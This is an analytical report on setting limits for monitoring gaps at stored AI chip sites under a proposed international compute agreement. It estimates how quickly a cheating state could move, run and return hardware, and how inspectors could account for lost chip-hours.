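The formula assumes that the chips work together efficiently, and Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Chips on a slow or badly configured network spend time waiting for each other's results. A covert site assembled in a hurry would probably achieve less than half of peak speed. The earlier one-month example used a third of the H100's 16-bit peak. At that rate, r is about 3.3 × 10^14 and every time in the table triples.

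Very large stores also gain less from extra chips than the formula implies. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and update the model before the next step can begin. More chips allow a bigger batch, but beyond a certain size, increasing it further adds little to what the model learns in each step. A hundred thousand chips would therefore be unlikely to produce a good model from 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours. They could train a bigger model more efficiently, but that would take longer.

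Both effects make the real run time longer than the calculated one. Planners should still use the draft's faster rate, because a limit that is too long could let a run go unnoticed, while one that is too short leads to extra inspections. The parties could agree on a slower rate for a particular store if its hardware clearly justifies it, for example because its servers have no fast network cards. The value of r is uncertain by a factor of about three, which is less than the effect of moving from one threshold to the next.

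### How many chips are significant

The formula can also be solved for the number of chips that could complete a run within a gap of a given length. The figures below are for switched-off racks, where handling time is close to zero. They too are illustrative and use the draft's rate.

| Length of gap | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,170 | 11,700 | 117,000 |
| 7 days | 167 | 1,670 | 16,700 |
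| 30 days | 39 | 390 | 3,900 |

A store with fewer chips than the number shown could not finish the run within the gap by itself. A cheat using crated chips would need more, because moving and installing them takes up part of the gap. If that took two days of a seven-day gap, for instance, the cheat would need about 2,340 chips to complete 10^24 FLOP in the remaining five days.

A thief who does not intend to return the chips can keep running them long after the gap ends, until somebody finds them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical limit on the length of a training run. At the draft's rate, about 32 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time, so a theft of four eight-chip servers could be significant. Inspectors would be unlikely to find such a small cluster afterwards, so they would have to notice that the servers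 were missing.

A store of 500 chips is too small to complete a 10^24 run during a week-long gap in monitoring, so theft is a greater concern than covert use on the spot. The store holds more than enough chips for a significant theft, so inspectors should count them after such a gap.

### Stored chips that join another run

The calculations so far assume that the stored chips do all the work, but they might do only part of it. Developers already spread large runs over several sites, and Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects a cheating state to do the same, and warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

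Suppose a party has 1,000 chips at a hidden site, which would need 11.7 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. After about six days, when half the run is finished, the party uses a power cut at a store of 10,000 switched-off chips to do the other half, which takes 14 hours. A gap limit of 24 hours would not catch this, even though the stored chips would need 28 hours to do the whole run themselves.

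Disconnecting the store from outside networks would not prevent it either, because somebody can pause a training run, carry the half-trained model to the store on a drive, and resume the run there.

Inspectors could deal with this by counting chip-hours instead of asking whether each gap could hide a complete run. The same MIRI report proposes this kind of accounting for working data centres, where the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At the draft's rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. A ten-hour gap at a store of 10,000 chips adds 100,000 unverified chip-hours, more than a third of that amount. Inspectors could add up these hours across all of a party's stores and investigate before the sum nears 281,000.

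The safe margin depends on how many undeclared chips a party may have, which nobody can know exactly. Isabel Juniewicz, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. China would have to declare these chips under the draft. If it left out 1 per cent of the median figure, the missing 6,600 chips could complete a 10^24 run in less than two days without using any stored chips.

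A gap limit is most useful where the parties have found most of each other's chips. If a party may still have many thousands hidden, a tighter gap limit does little good, and inspectors would do better to look for the hidden chips. If it has only a few hundred hidden, stored chips could make a real difference to what it can achieve, so it is worth having a limit that allows a gap to supply only part of a run.

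### Fine-tuning and heavy inference

A cheat can start from a strong existing model and use post-training to add skills or improve its reasoning, without repeating the computing that went into the original model. The draft's ceiling for post-training is 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips would reach in 28 hours and 10,000 in 2.8 hours. MIRI notes that researchers understand the effect of computing on ability much less well in post-training than in pre-training. But for a party that already has a frontier model, a covert post-training run is probably more valuable than a new model trained with ten times as many FLOP.

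That is an argument for basing the gap limit on 10^23 instead of 10^24. But the limit for a large store would then be an hour or two at most, and no inspector could get there in time. Smaller stores could manage the stricter figure, since 100 chips would need 11.7 days to do that much computing. If the parties chose 10^24 for every store, a gap just within the limit could hide nearly ten forbidden post-training runs. They might reasonably accept that risk at first, but they should do so knowingly.

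The draft sets no FLOP ceiling on inference, the running of a trained model. A party could use a gap to run thousands of copies of an existing model on AI research that the agreement forbids. *Mechanisms to Verify* acknowledges that future rules may need to focus on inference or post-training. A single gap of a day or so would probably not yield much research, but months of repeated gaps might.

H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of inference. Scher and colleagues chose the unit because calculation speed matters more than memory in training, but in inference memory often matters as much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that gains in inference can be much larger than gains in raw speed, and Epoch AI has built an index to measure them. A Russian news article on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that an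 NVIDIA GB300 chip can handle eight times as much agent work as an H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. The index measures potential performance, but when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

A store of GB300s could therefore do several times more inference than a store of older chips with the same number of H100-equivalents. The draft's register already lists each chip's type, so inspectors would know which stores held GB300s and could give them priority after a gap.

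## Timing removal, installation, use and return

The run-time formula applies to chips that already have power, cooling and a network. For chips in crates or unplugged racks, handling time matters too. There is no known published timing of a covert round trip, so the best evidence comes from companies that installed or moved large numbers of servers in a hurry. The estimates below are illustrative arithmetic based on those cases, with assumptions where evidence is lacking.

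### What a cheat would have to move

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips, one generation newer than the GB200 version. Lenovo, which sells it, rates each chip at 4,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second with a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and the speed is half that without it. The lower speed is about 2.3 times an H100's, so one rack is as fast as about 164 H100s. The GB200 version weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar.

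Servers in crates are lighter. NVIDIA's DGX B300, an eight-chip server of the same generation, weighs 208 kg in its packaging, and a pallet truck can move it. The box is about 1.2 metres long and just over a metre high, and about 38 would cover the floor of a long lorry trailer. Each server has about as much computing power as 18 H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Crated eight-chip servers | 72-chip racks | Power the racks draw |
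|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | 4 trays from one rack | 30 kW |
| 1,000 | 55 | 6 | 0.8 MW |
| 10,000 | 550 | 61 | 8 MW |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 610 | 82 MW |

The first row matters for theft. A GB300 rack holds 18 slide-out trays of four chips each, and Lenovo lists each tray at 29 kg. Four trays weigh 116 kg and are equivalent to 36 H100s, slightly more than the 32 that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would fit in the back of a car, although the thief would still need a suitable rack to run them in.

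Older hardware takes up more room. A store of 10,000 actual H100s in eight-chip servers would fill 1,250 crates, compared with 550 for the newer machines. The estimates below use the newer machines because they are the quickest to move for a given amount of computing.

### How fast racks can leave a building

The best-documented hurried move happened in December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. He wanted to close a Sacramento data centre that cost the company over $100 million a year and move its servers to Portland, Oregon. A manager told him this would take at least six to nine months. Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023), which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that an improvised crew moved over 700 racks in three days, using every available truck in the city.

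Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story* quotes the biography's account of the removal. The racks weighed about 1.1 tonnes each and were still plugged in when the crew arrived. Musk opened the floor panels with a pocket knife to reach the cables. The crew wheeled the racks out without crates and tied them down with shop-bought straps. They had loaded only four racks by three o'clock on the first day, when the building's operator told them to stop. Musk carried on, and his cousin hired a cheap removal firm he found online.

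Moving 700 racks in three days works out to about 230 a day, or ten an hour around the clock. At that rate, a crew could empty a store of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which fills 61 racks, in about six hours. A rehearsed crew could probably go faster, since stored racks would already be unplugged and the crew would have brought enough lorries. But Twitter's racks were somewhat lighter and apparently air-cooled, so they didn't need draining.

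Forecasts made before the move were less accurate. Asia Business Daily quotes an estimate of two weeks for the whole job, one week to move the computers and one to connect them. The data centre had about 5,200 racks, so even at the pace the crew achieved, loading them all would have taken about three weeks. The manager's estimate of six to nine months implies 19 to 29 racks a day, or about one an hour. She had to keep Twitter running throughout, so her figure is a fair guide to careful commercial work but weak evidence of how fast a crew can load lorries.

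Musk told the BBC that shutting Twitter's Sacramento site had been "quite catastrophic" because much of the company's software depended on it (Fortune, 2023). He later said the code contained 70,000 references to Sacramento. A covert training run would avoid most of this trouble, because the cheat could write and test its software for the hidden site in advance.

### Colossus and the 19 days

The usual example of fast installation is Colossus, the computer xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. According to NVIDIA (2024), xAI and NVIDIA built the facility and its 100,000-chip computer in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* calls the 19 days a little misleading, because they cover only the time from setting up the hardware to its first use for training.

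The 19-day figure is more relevant for a cheat with a finished building. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* describes almost 200 groups of eight racks, with 64 chips per rack, or about 1,560 racks. If xAI installed all of them in the 19 days, it averaged about 82 a day.

It is not clear that xAI installed the whole machine in 19 days. Data Center Frontier reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it did. But NVIDIA's press release says only that training began in that time, and xAI could have started on part of the machine while crews installed the rest. If only a quarter of the racks were ready, the average falls to about 21 racks a day. Lockwood, whose website covers supercomputers, also gives the 19 days but cites NVIDIA, so his notes are not an independent measurement.

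Colossus is still a better guide to what one site can do than NVIDIA's more impressive figures for cloud companies. The investor Tunguz (2025) quotes NVIDIA's statement that large cloud companies were each deploying nearly 1,000 of its 72-chip racks a week, or more than 140 a day. Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* reports the same statement in words that could mean the companies' combined total. Three months later, NVIDIA said in its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that factories were producing about 1,000 racks a week, too few to supply several customers at that rate. Cloud companies also spread their racks over many buildings.

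### One rack in six hours

A single rack can be ready much sooner than the Colossus average suggests. Mentat's *Six hours off the truck* reports that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, received one of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin racks on 31 May 2026. The rack passed NVIDIA's diagnostic tests about six and a half hours after it came off the lorry. Dell advertises that its own racks can run workloads in just over six hours, and TechTarget's *Dell AI Factory gets rack-scale infrastructure refresh* repeats the figure. These sources are hardly independent, since Dell supplied CoreWeave's rack.

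They also describe new racks that the manufacturer tested just before delivery. Lenovo tests its liquid-cooled racks this way so that customers can use them immediately. A rack that has spent two years in a warehouse and then travelled by lorry is more likely than a new one to have a loose connection, a leak or out-of-date software. For some time, most stored racks will also be older models. NVIDIA says it is still ramping up production of its Vera Rubin racks, although several cloud companies already run them.

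CoreWeave's rack also had to complete a full validation run of 147 hours, or about six days. A company does this so that the rack will work reliably for years, but a cheat who needs the rack for a few days could start the real training run as soon as the basic tests passed and replace trays as they failed. Lenovo advises customers to keep spare trays equal to at least 2 per cent of those in use, which would be 22 for a site with 61 racks. Lenovo's figure is a guide to stocking spares, and the failure rate after a lorry journey could be higher or lower.

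Commercial installation probably takes much longer than it has to. Microsoft told investors that in its largest regions it had cut the time from delivery to use for new chips by nearly half in a year. BTW Media explains that during this interval a delivered chip waits for racks, networking, cooling, power, testing and software checks. Microsoft did not give the number of days, so its statement cannot be used in a timeline. But if a company that loses money on every idle chip could nearly halve the wait, a state in a hurry could probably shorten it too.

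### What preparation can and cannot shorten

A state that planned to cheat would prepare the hidden site before the gap in monitoring began. The difference between Colossus's 122 days and its 19, about a hundred days, gives a rough idea of how much work could be done in advance. Most of that time presumably went on the building, power and cooling. According to Lockwood, portable gas generators supplied part of the power, so a hidden site might not need a large grid connection.

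The preparation would have to be specific to the hardware. Twitter's manager warned Musk that the rooms in Portland needed upgrading because the racks there had different power requirements. Liquid-cooled racks are even more demanding. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack draws 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW, while TechRadar notes that many data centres can support no more than 60 kW per rack. The floor would also have to carry the racks' weight.

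Besides the racks, the site would need two kinds of network, management computers and storage, as in NVIDIA's reference design for GB200 clusters. A state could install all of this and lay the cables beforehand, using spare or older equipment. Each GB300 tray has four fast network ports, so 61 racks need about 4,400 connections. At a minute each, 20 people could make these connections within four hours if the cables were already measured and labelled.

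Some steps take time even if the crew has practised them, and few can be skipped. Each rack has to go through the store's doors and travel by lorry. Lenovo ships its racks without water, and a state would probably move them dry too. At the destination, the crew would have to fill each rack with coolant, let out trapped air and check for leaks. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* list the equipment needed, including a pump, an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder and a lift. The steps also include applying the latest firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and the guidelines note that some clusters need matching versions.

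Faults caused by storage or transport are even harder to prepare for, because they appear only when somebody switches the rack on. A state could reduce the delay by keeping spare parts at the site, but it could not know which racks would fail.

### A timeline for 61 unplugged racks

The table below applies these figures to 10,000 H100-equivalents in unplugged racks. The fastest and central columns assume a state with a finished site, spare networking and rehearsed crews. The fastest column also assumes that nearly everything works the first time. The slow column is closer to commercial practice. Installation includes power, cooling and the network because the published times do not separate them.

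| Step | Fastest | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the store and bring up lorries | 0.5 h | 1 h | 4 h |
| Load the racks | 3 h | 6 h | 61 h |
| Drive to the site | 1 h | 4 h | 12 h |
| Install and connect | 6.5 h | 18 h | 72 h |
| Test | 2 h | 12 h | 147 h |
| *From opening the store to starting the run* | *13 h* | *36 h* | *10 days* |
| Shut down, drain and disconnect | 1 h | 4 h | 24 h |
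| Load the racks | 3 h | 6 h | 61 h |
| Drive back | 1 h | 4 h | 12 h |
| Put the last lorry's racks in place | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| *From ending the run to return* | *6 h* | *16 h* | *4 days* |
| **Handling time** | **19 h** | **52 h** | **about 2 weeks** |

The central loading estimate uses the Sacramento rate of ten racks an hour. The fastest assumes that a rehearsed crew doubles that rate, and the slowest uses the manager's rate of one rack an hour. The fastest installation estimate assumes enough crews to work on every rack at once, with each rack taking the six and a half hours CoreWeave reported. The central estimate uses the full Colossus rate of 82 racks a day, and the slowest assumes that only a quarter of Colossus was ready when training began. The slowest testing time comes from CoreWeave's validation run. The times for driving, the shorter tests, draining the racks and putting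 them back are assumptions.

Several steps can overlap. The first lorry can leave while crews load the second, and installation can start when the first arrives. With 12 racks on each lorry, the first would reach the site after about six hours in the central case, so the run would start after 36 hours instead of the 41 needed to do the steps one after another. The cheat could save a few more hours by starting the run on the first racks and adding the others later. On the return, crews could drain and load some racks while others were on the road.

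The steps in the fastest column already overlap almost as much as they can. After the last lorry leaves the store, the drive, installation and test for its racks still have to happen in sequence, which takes nine and a half hours. More people can speed up loading, but not the drive or the diagnostic programs.

The earlier example of two days to get chips running and two to return them was invented, but it falls between the central and slow estimates. Planners should pay more attention to the fastest estimate. Achieving it would take a well-organised state, but companies or hired crews have done something close to each part of it.

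### Crated servers

Crates take about as long to remove as racks. A store of 10,000 H100-equivalents holds 550 crates. If several forklifts together load 100 crates an hour, removing them all takes about five and a half hours, and twice as many forklifts would take less than three. These rates are assumptions based on ordinary warehouse work. The crates would fill about 15 lorries, compared with six for the racks.

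The crew then has to unpack each crated server at the hidden site, lift the 168 kg machine into a rack, and connect it. If a team with a lift takes half an hour per server, 50 teams would need five and a half hours for 550 servers. If each team took an hour per server, 25 teams would need 22 hours. The crew would have to do the same work in reverse before returning the servers in their crates.

In the fastest case, teams mount servers while others connect and test those already in place, so only repacking adds to the total, and handling time rises from 19 hours to about 25. In the central case, mounting and repacking both add their full 22 hours, for a total of about four days. At the commercial pace, with ten teams taking two hours per server, the total would be around three weeks.

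All of this assumes whole servers. Loose chips would take longer, because somebody would have to build them into servers first.

### Switched-off racks

A cheat who uses racks where they stand can skip nearly all of these steps and needs only power, cooling and a start-up check.

How long the racks take to start depends on the condition the owner left them in. If the coolant is still in the pipes and the equipment has been kept in good order, they might be running a job within an hour, which is the fastest estimate for starting and stopping them. The central estimate is eight hours, which allows time to refill some racks, update software and replace failed parts. The full 147-hour validation would take about six days, but an owner who is cheating has little reason to wait for it.

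Technicians can start many racks at once, so a large hall takes about as long to start up as a small one. But a larger hall would have more failures to deal with, so the central estimate is probably too low for the largest halls.

Installed racks take longer to remove than unplugged ones because the crew first has to disconnect and drain them. The Sacramento crew also had to pull the plugs, but probably had no coolant to deal with. The estimates below add one hour for disconnecting and draining in the fastest case and four in the central case. A thief who wanted only a few chips could leave the rack in place and pull out some of its trays. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes servers whose coolant lines a technician can disconnect with one hand before sliding out the trays. The GB300 has a different design, but removing four of its trays might well take half an hour.

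### Removal and handling times by size of store

Each range in the table runs from the fastest estimate to the central one. The table omits slow estimates because a gap limit should not depend on the other side being slow. Removal time runs from opening the store until the last lorry leaves. For switched-off racks, handling time refers to using them in place.

| Storage | H100-equivalents | Removal time | Handling time |
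|---|---|---|---|
| Crated servers | 36 | 15–30 min | – |
| | 1,000 | 1–2 h | 14–38 h |
| | 10,000 | 3–7 h | 1–4 days |
| | 100,000 | 28–56 h | 8–29 days |
| Unplugged racks | 36 | 30–60 min | – |
| | 1,000 | 1–2 h | 13–34 h |
| | 10,000 | 4–7 h | 19–52 h |
| | 100,000 | 31–62 h | 5–11 days |
| Switched-off racks | 36 | 30–60 min | – |
| | 1,000 | 2–6 h | 1–8 h |
| | 10,000 | 5–11 h | 1–8 h |
| | 100,000 | 32–66 h | 1–8 h |

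The rows for 36 H100-equivalents have no handling time because a set that small would need about a year for the forbidden run, so a thief would not plan to return it during the same gap. For the 610 racks in the largest store, installation speed depends on the number of crews. The central estimate uses the Colossus rate, and the fastest assumes twice that. The crated figures for the largest store assume the same number of mounting teams as for the smaller store, so a state with more people could finish faster.

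A cheat might finish sooner by taking only some of the chips. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, but moving them there and back in racks would take at least five days. With 10,000, the run would take 28 hours and the handling 19 in the fastest case, for a total of about two days. For a very large store of crates or unplugged racks, planners should therefore look for the number of chips that gives the shortest total time, which may be a small part of the stock.

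The least certain estimate is the time to restart racks that have been off for months or years, because none of these cases involved idle hardware. It is also the most important, because switched-off racks are the quickest to misuse. The time to mount crated servers is almost as uncertain, as is the number of faults that a lorry journey causes. Those faults could lengthen a test from two hours to two days. xAI could resolve the doubt about Colossus by disclosing how many chips were used in the first training run.

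A timed trial would improve most of these figures. The parties could take a dozen racks and a few dozen crated servers, load them, drive them a fixed distance, install them in a prepared hall, run a standard training job for several hours and bring them back. Inspectors would time each step and count the faults. The crew should repeat the trial until its times stop falling, because a first attempt can be very slow, as it was in Sacramento. To test switched-off racks, the parties could leave some idle for three months and others for a year, then time each group from the start order until the training job is running.

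A party that wanted to allow longer lapses could have its crew work slowly in such a trial. Timing an outside contractor who is paid more for finishing sooner would give a more reliable result.

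## Setting the gap limit, with three worked examples

A gap limit has to combine estimates of how long a cheat needs to handle the chips and how long the chips need to compute. The formula below and the limits calculated from it are this report's own, based on the MIRI draft's thresholds and the handling times estimated above.

### From hidden computing to a time limit

Suppose no device covers a store for a time G. A cheat who has to return the chips before the gap ends loses the handling time, H, and has G − H left for computing. With N H100-equivalents that each perform r FLOP per second, the most the cheat can compute unseen is:

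hidden computing = N × r × (G − H)

If G is shorter than H, the hidden computing is zero. The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes every chip runs at the draft's optimistic speed for all the remaining time.

The parties must then decide how much hidden computing they can accept. If F is the size of the forbidden run and f is the fraction of it that one gap may hide, the limit is the value of G at which the hidden computing equals f × F:

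gap limit = H + f × F / (N × r)

The last term is f times the number of hours the whole store would need for the forbidden run. If the run would take 100 hours, handling would take 10 hours, and f is a tenth, the gap limit is 10 + 10 = 20 hours.

Setting f at 1 would let a single gap hide a whole run. f should be well below 1, because stored chips may do only part of a run that other chips finish, and because a cheater can save a half-trained model and continue in the next gap. The examples use f = 0.1. With F at 10^24 FLOP, f × F is 10^23 FLOP, which is also the draft's ceiling for post-training. A gap within the limit could therefore hide one post-training run of the largest permitted size, but not a bigger one.

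### What inspectors can conclude from the length of a gap

If a gap is shorter than the removal time, no significant number of chips can have left, and inspectors need only log the gap. When F is 10^24, the removal time is very short, because two crated servers hold a significant number of chips and a crew could carry them out in 15 minutes. For most crated stores, inspectors will therefore need to do a count after almost every real gap.

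If a gap is longer than the removal time but within the limit, counting and authenticating the chips is enough to resolve it, because any theft would leave chips missing or replaced with fakes. If all the chips are present and genuine, and the cameras have worked since the gap ended, the chips either never left or came back before it ended, and they cannot have done more than the tolerated fraction of a run.

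A monitoring gap longer than the limit breaks custody. A count of the chips alone cannot restore it, because a count does not show whether anyone used the chips during the gap.

For racks left installed, only the limit on use in place applies, but inspectors should still check for missing trays after a gap of half an hour or more.

### 1,000 H100-equivalents in crates

A warehouse holds 55 crated servers with the capacity of 1,000 H100s. The fastest estimate of the handling time is 14 hours, and the central estimate is 38. The chips would need another 28 hours to complete a tenth of the forbidden run. Adding the two times gives a limit of 42 hours with the fastest estimate and 66 hours with the central one. If every device failed at 18:00 on a Friday, the 42 hours would run out at noon on Sunday.

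Suppose monitoring returned after 20 hours, and inspectors counted the servers and confirmed they were genuine. The chips could have computed for at most six hours, about 2 per cent of the run, so the inspectors could still presume that the store was intact.

Two-thirds of this limit is computing time, so halving f to 0.05 would cut the limit from 42 hours to 28. A cheat gains nothing by taking fewer servers, since half as many would need twice the computing time and nearly the same handling time.

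### 10,000 H100-equivalents in unplugged racks

This store holds 61 racks, and the fastest handling time is 19 hours. Its chips would take 2.8 hours to do a tenth of the run, so the limit is the sum, about 22 hours. With the central handling time of 52 hours, the limit would be about 55 hours.

The limit here depends almost entirely on the handling time. Doubling f would add less than three hours, whereas replacing the fastest handling estimate with the central one would add 33. Negotiators with a store like this would do better to fund timed handling trials than to argue about f.

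A cheat could finish slightly sooner by taking only 42 of the 61 racks. Loading fewer racks saves nearly two hours over the two journeys, and computing on fewer chips adds just over one, so the total falls from about 22 hours to 21. Strictly, the limit should be the shortest total time across all the numbers of chips the cheat might take.

This also means that a larger store of unplugged racks doesn't need a much shorter limit. If the store held 100,000 H100-equivalents and the crews loaded no faster, the cheat would still do best to take about 42 racks, and the limit would stay near 21 hours. Large stores become much more dangerous when the racks are connected.

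### 100,000 H100-equivalents left installed

A hall with 610 installed racks might be running a job an hour after someone decides to start it. A tenth of the forbidden run would take another 17 minutes, so the limit is 77 minutes. If we instead assumed the central estimate of eight hours to start the racks, the limit would be a little over eight hours. A hall that started in one hour could finish the whole run within that limit, in less than four hours.

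A single model would probably not train well at that pace, for the reasons given earlier about very large numbers of chips. But a cheat could split the hall's chips among several smaller jobs, so the parties should not count on this to slow anyone down.

An inspector could reach the hall within 77 minutes only if already stationed nearby. Any full monitoring failure that only a visit could fix would therefore break custody, even if the cause was innocent.

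### Guarding against a larger run

The parties might plan around a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to the size of today's largest runs. The computing term then grows a hundredfold while the handling time stays the same. The limit becomes 118 days for the crated store, 12.5 days for the unplugged racks and 29 hours for the installed hall.

This makes the hall's limit workable, since an inspector could usually meet it by taking the next flight. But a 29-hour gap could hide 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling for any training run.

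The 118-day limit for the crated store correctly reflects how slowly 1,000 chips would work towards 10^26 FLOP, but nobody should leave a store unwatched for that long. A sensible cap is the interval between routine counts, which would be a month if the parties copied the IAEA.

A bigger target run also means that only larger thefts matter. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 3,200 H100-equivalents. That is more than the crated store holds and equal to about 20 racks from the unplugged store. A fast crew would need an hour and a half to remove 20 racks, compared with half an hour for the four trays that matter at 10^24. The parties could therefore count the store less often, but they would be accepting the loss of a few servers, any one of which could do a useful amount of smaller-scale training.

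### Choosing a safety margin

The formula's computing term is more cautious than its handling term. The speed the draft assumes for computing may be up to three times faster than a hurried covert site could achieve. The handling term has no similar margin, because it is based on companies and hired crews that were in a hurry but had not practised for months.

A state could drill its lorry crews on replica racks until they were much faster than any commercial record. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya similarly points out that people attacking monitoring electronics can test their methods in secret on replicas of a verification system and use only the ones that prove reliable.

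A simple margin is to count only half of a store's fastest handling time until timed trials give a better figure. The choice of half is a judgement. The table uses this margin with f at 0.1 and rounds the final limits down.

| Store | Run to prevent | Fastest handling time | Computing allowed | Limit | Limit with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crated | 10^24 FLOP | 14 h | 28 h | 42 h | 35 h |
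| 10,000 in unplugged racks | 10^24 FLOP | 19 h | 2.8 h | 22 h | 12 h |
| 100,000 installed | 10^24 FLOP | 1 h | 17 min | 77 min | 45 min |
| 1,000 crated | 10^26 FLOP | 14 h | 117 days | 118 days | 1 month (cap) |
| 10,000 in unplugged racks | 10^26 FLOP | 19 h | 11.7 days | 12.5 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 installed | 10^26 FLOP | 1 h | 28 h | 29 h | 28 h |

The margin affects the unplugged racks the most, nearly halving their limit for the smaller run, so their owner would have a good reason to take part in the trials. If the best crew anyone could assemble never beat 19 hours, the parties could safely restore much of the lost time.

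### Repeated gaps and dummy servers

The formula treats each gap separately, which is valid only if the chips were really in the store between gaps. If the unplugged racks go unmonitored for 11 hours on each of two consecutive Mondays, both gaps are within the 12-hour limit.

If inspectors authenticate the racks between the two gaps, a cheat who used the first must have returned the racks and must remove them again to use the second. Handling time therefore counts against each gap separately. Subtracting half the handling time, or 9.5 hours, from each gap leaves 1.5 hours of possible computing in each, for a total of 30,000 chip-hours, or about 11 per cent of a forbidden run. Treating the two gaps as a single gap of 22 hours would give 125,000 chip-hours, or 44 per cent, which would be unfair to the owner.

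If nobody authenticates the racks, the cheat can leave dummies behind. The real racks leave during the first gap, start computing about 13 hours after it began, and keep computing all week while the cameras record no activity. The cheat stops them in time to swap them back during the second gap. By then they have computed for about 160 hours, enough for more than five forbidden runs. The handling delay occurs only once, and the cheat needs the second gap only if somebody is going to check the racks later.

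Dummies on this scale are a realistic threat. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a government inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. These are allegations, and one of the accused, Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

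A count based on stickers would therefore be weak evidence. Authentication means confirming, for at least a random sample of chips, that the device in each case is a working chip of the declared type and identity.

Inspectors can solve this problem by treating two gaps, and all the time between them, as a single gap if they did not authenticate the chips in between. In the example, that gap would last more than a week and break custody. The owner would then want a prompt count after every gap, because a second failure before the count could break custody.

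### A cumulative allowance

A gap at the limit may hide a tenth of a forbidden run, so ten of them could add up to a whole run, even with a count after each one. The parties therefore need an annual allowance as well as a limit on each gap.

An allowance of 30 per cent of a 10^24 run would be about 84,000 chip-hours in any twelve months, added up across all of a party's stores. Each gap would count as the number of chips multiplied by the hours beyond the credited handling time. A party that used its whole allowance to cheat would need more than three years to finish one run.

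As an example, suppose one party owns all three stores:

| Month | Gap | Chip-hours added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Installed hall, 40 minutes | 16,700 | 16,700 |
| June | Crated store, 20 hours | 13,000 | 29,700 |
| September | Unplugged racks, 11 hours | 15,000 | 44,700 |
| November | Installed hall, 44 minutes | 23,300 | 68,000 |
| December | Installed hall, 44 minutes | 23,300 | 91,300 |

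Every gap is within its own limit, but the December failure takes the party over the allowance, so it counts as a custody break. The hall accounts for most of the total, although its three gaps together lasted only about two hours.

The allowance could be stricter. At 10 per cent, a cheat would need ten years to complete a run, but a single gap at the limit would use up the year's allowance, and the next gap at any store could count as a custody break. A party with dozens of stores would probably refuse those terms. The parties could start at 30 per cent and lower the allowance once they knew how often equipment fails without tampering.

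### A cheat who must stay hidden

These limits assume that a cheat will use any gap that is long enough, though in practice the risk of being caught may deter them.

Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, set out the idea for cryptography. They describe a participant who is willing to break the rules but doesn't want to be caught, a type they think is common in business, politics and diplomacy. They measure a protocol by its *deterrence factor*, the lowest probability that the honest participants will detect an attempt to cheat. Their basic protocol has a factor of one half, which they can raise to nine tenths with more computing.

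Cankaya applies this to rival states. He argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. A state that wants to stay hidden fails the first time it is caught, unlike an open attacker, which can keep trying. Inspectors can therefore rely on random checks, which are much cheaper than making every violation impossible. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), a paper in operations research, uses a similar condition: inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less by violating than by complying.

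Suppose being caught would harm a state twenty times as much as a secret run would benefit it. Any chance of detection above 5 per cent would then be enough to deter it. Setting f at 0.1 also helps, because a cheating state would need at least ten gaps to complete a run in the store. If each gap carried an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance of being caught at least once over ten gaps would be about 65 per cent.

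Random checks work best against large violations. If a cheat has replaced 42 of 61 racks with dummies, an inspector who opens three at random will find at least one dummy 97 per cent of the time. If a thief has replaced two of 55 crated servers, opening three crates will find a dummy only about 11 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a small theft therefore requires checking nearly every crate, although a small theft is also worth less to the thief.

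The chance of detection needed to deter a cheat depends on what the cheat stands to gain. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a covert adversary as one that complies only if monitoring makes detection highly likely. Aumann and Lindell themselves do not assume that a cheat will always put avoiding detection above what it could gain. Scher and colleagues think that a developer that built and controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and a state that expected that might accept almost any risk. A tenth of a 10^24 run offers far less, so a modest chance of detection should deter most states from exploiting a single gap. That chance would be a less reliable deterrent to a state that believed the run was the last step it needed to reach superintelligence.

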